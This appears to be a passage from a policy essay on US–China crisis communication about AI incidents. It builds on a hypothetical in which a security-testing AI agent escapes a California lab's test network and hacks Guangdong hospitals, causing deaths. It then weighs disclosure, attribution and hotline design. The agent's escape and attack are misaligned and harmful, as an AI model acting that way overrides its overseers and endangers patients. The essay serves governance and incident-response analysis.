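Suppose a laboratory in California is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. The agent gets out of the test network and breaks into 40 hospitals in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Doctors lose access to patients' records, ambulances have to turn back, and three patients die. This scenario puts the United States in the position China was in when the pandemic began, though a Chinese agent could as easily break into American hospitals.

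Each part of the case has a precedent. Huxiu's examples of recent AI incidents include an agent that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware, which locks files and demands a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A researcher stopped it on the evening of the first day by registering a web address. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts switched off their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough.

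A call in the first few hours could do even more good in the hospital case. If the agent were still running on the laboratory's own computers, the staff could shut it down, which no government can do to a virus. They could also tell the hospitals how the agent got in. It would be difficult to persuade the laboratory, and then Washington, to make the call.

Both the laboratory and the US government would have reasons not to disclose the incident. The laboratory would face claims for damages and might lose customers. Missouri's lawsuit over masks and the countersuit in Wuhan show how quickly each country's courts can become involved in a dispute. The US government would have to admit that American software had killed Chinese patients. It would also reveal how well the agent could hack, and Chinese officials might doubt that such a useful weapon had escaped by accident.

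Concealment would be even riskier, however. Others will accuse a government of negligence or lying if they discover that it hid an outbreak, but they may conclude that it ordered an attack if they discover that it hid a break-in at hospitals. Chinese investigators would have a fair chance of catching the Americans because they could examine the hospitals' computers. Washington would therefore probably do better to admit the break-in. But the laboratory's managers would first decide whether to report it, and they might think mostly about their company and try to fix the problem quietly.

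The laboratory would have the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. A cloud company might have records of the computers the agent used, and the hospitals would have traces of the intrusion. Each country would therefore hold part of the evidence, which would make the case more like the cholera outbreak in Haiti than the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

Even so, Chinese investigators could not tell from the hospitals' computers whether anyone in California had told the agent to attack. They would need the AI company's logs, which may contain trade secrets and a usable guide to breaking into hospitals. The company would probably refuse to hand them over, as would a Chinese company in its place. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' training processes or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).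 A refusal is weak evidence of guilt if an innocent party would probably refuse too, as the Bayes example for the Wuhan laboratories showed.

The laboratory could reduce suspicion without opening its files by sending China a cryptographic hash of the logs on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from the files that doesn't reveal their contents and changes if anyone alters them. If the two governments later agreed on an inspection, the inspectors could recompute the hash to check that the files were the same ones. This would not reveal anything the laboratory had deleted before it computed the hash, but the laboratory would still be offering more than China did when it told laboratories to destroy early virus samples.

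Identifying the AI model used in an attack may not show who was responsible, because a model can have many users and thieves can copy its weights. If five groups, including the developer, had copies and were equally likely to be responsible, proof that the model carried out the attack would leave only a 20 per cent chance that the developer did it. Distillation also makes the model itself harder to identify, since a model trained on another's outputs may behave like the original.

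Accusations of theft could therefore serve as alibis. Before the Beijing summit, a White House memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After a break-in, the Californian laboratory could suggest that a Chinese thief had run a stolen copy. Beijing could reply that Washington was inventing an excuse, and neither side could easily prove its case.

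Americans could also mistakenly blame China for an attack because the attacker used a Chinese model. Huxiu reports that Chinese models process about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. A criminal in any country could use one of them to attack an American hospital. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. He may be right about the models, but that would not show that the attackers were Chinese.

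People in both countries would gain from making accusations. Chinese officials would have three deaths to explain. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed the update. If Guangdong's hospitals had been equally careless, their managers and the provincial government would much rather talk about an American attack. In the United States, the laboratory could deflect questions about its safety by blaming thieves, and politicians who want stricter chip controls would have a new argument. Blaming China probably did little to increase Trump's vote in 2020, but he and his party still thought it worth trying.

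The outcome would depend heavily on who noticed first. If the laboratory found the break-in before anyone had died, Washington could present its call as help, and Beijing would have little reason to make it public. If the hospitals found it first and the deaths were already in the news, the first call would probably be a complaint. The incident channel might still help convince Beijing that no further attack was coming, but it would be much less likely to prevent public accusations.

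### COVID-19 as a warning

Wilkinson and colleagues call the pandemic "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". They compare it with WannaCry and the 2008 financial crisis, and conclude that a crisis is least likely to lead to new international rules when its origin is disputed, its experts have become politicised and there is a particular culprit to blame. The prospects are best when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, has a clear cause and falls to existing institutions. The hospital case does not meet most of these conditions, because only one country is hurt and the other is the obvious culprit.

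They advise preparing for an AI crisis now, since governments will have no time to negotiate during one. They suggest drafting agreements, settling which AI risks are unacceptable, and giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. As an example of early drafting, they cite an amendment to the ozone treaty that was drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016.

The comparison supports preparation better than it supports the paper's list of favourable conditions. COVID-19 hurt all the major powers and they still failed to cooperate, so shared harm is not enough. The paper also suggested in March 2026 that rapid progress might become possible only when the consequences of inaction grew too serious to ignore. Two months later, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue, although no disaster had occurred. This is only a partial counterexample, because the two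 governments accepted no binding limits and the paper allows for limited cooperation on narrow topics.

### Learning from older hotlines

Other researchers have focused on designing a channel that could keep working during a dispute. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared American and Chinese policy documents on AI and found shared concerns, including about whether systems are reliable and transparent. Karson and Koh draw on nuclear, cyber and public health precedents to propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing technical facts, with questions of blame handled in other forums. Officials would use the line regularly for minor matters so that it would be ready for a major one.

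The existing communication lines between the US and China have a poor record. Calls on the main military line require 48 hours' notice. China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. It also cancelled several military dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Karson and Koh think a civilian line would be less likely to be disrupted by such crises.

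Leaving blame out of the channel makes sense after the pandemic, for the same reason that air-crash investigators do not assign liability. But Karson and Koh would also handle clearly hostile, state-run attacks through other channels, and at first nobody in Guangdong would know whether the break-in was such an attack. The channel would have to accept calls about incidents of unknown origin, or it would be useless in the hours when it could help most.

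Karson and Koh's choice of hosts is also open to question. They suggest the State Department and China's foreign ministry, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates American models, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates Chinese ones. The State Department and the foreign ministry both took a leading part in the public quarrel over the virus in 2020. Officials would find it hard to share awkward facts privately if they also had to defend their country in public. Karson and Koh also mention making the Cyberspace Administration the lead host in China, and the pandemic gives some reason to prefer technical agencies on both sides.

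That definition would probably exclude the cargo ship, because nobody needed an urgent, large-scale response once the senior analyst had rejected the report. Yet an American boarding party could have started a serious confrontation, and China would have learned a lot from hearing how the error happened. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. A military is unlikely to volunteer such a report to a rival, so a channel that starts with civilian accidents is more realistic, even though it leaves out some of the most dangerous mistakes.

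### An asset both sides want

There is a good argument that the US and China will find it harder to cooperate on AI than on disease, because no government wanted COVID-19 but both countries want the most capable AI. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but also looming competition. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

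Both countries want to get rid of a virus after an outbreak, but after the hospital break-in American officials would want to keep the AI agent and Chinese officials would want to know how to build one. A frank warning might also help the rival catch up, so each side has reason to worry about relative gains, as realists emphasise. Lasting limits on development would be the hardest form of cooperation, because a country that kept to them could lose its lead to one that cheated.

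The argument is weaker when applied to warnings. Nuclear weapons are also assets, yet Washington and Moscow opened a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox while secretly developing it as a weapon. Rivals can keep a dangerous capability and still want to hear quickly that an explosion, an outbreak or a break-in was an accident. Competition will probably make warnings shorter and less candid, but rivals still have a reason to send them.

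### Could it go better this time?

Some conditions for cooperation are more favourable than in 2020, when nearly 200 governments had to act against COVID-19. Laboratory games suggest that cooperation is much easier with one partner than with seven. Karson and Koh favour a bilateral channel partly for this reason, since the United States and China lead in advanced AI. But each country has several leading laboratories, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it. The two governments can still warn each other even if they cannot control everyone who might cause an incident.

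A bilateral line also leaves out other countries, much as the Federal Reserve's swap lines left out Africa. If the agent in Guangdong had used a flaw in common hospital software, clinics in Kenya would need the same warning, but the announcements don't commit either government to pass it on.

Officials in both countries take AI risk seriously. According to Karson and Koh, the Trump administration became more concerned after the American company Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a powerful new model, and Trump then signed an executive order to strengthen oversight. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. If both governments expect to need warnings themselves, neither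 has much reason to demand concessions for continuing to communicate.

The talks also began before either country had a disaster to explain. The two sides can agree much more easily on what counts as an incident, and on keeping blame out of the channel, while neither knows whether it will be making the first call or receiving it. But an early start doesn't guarantee cooperation. The IHR were nearly 15 years old when COVID-19 appeared, and the AI incident channel has had far less time and has none of their detail. In the hospital case, one rival would be the suspected source, as with COVID-19. Of the five points used to compare earlier outbreaks, that is the one that did most to encourage accusations.
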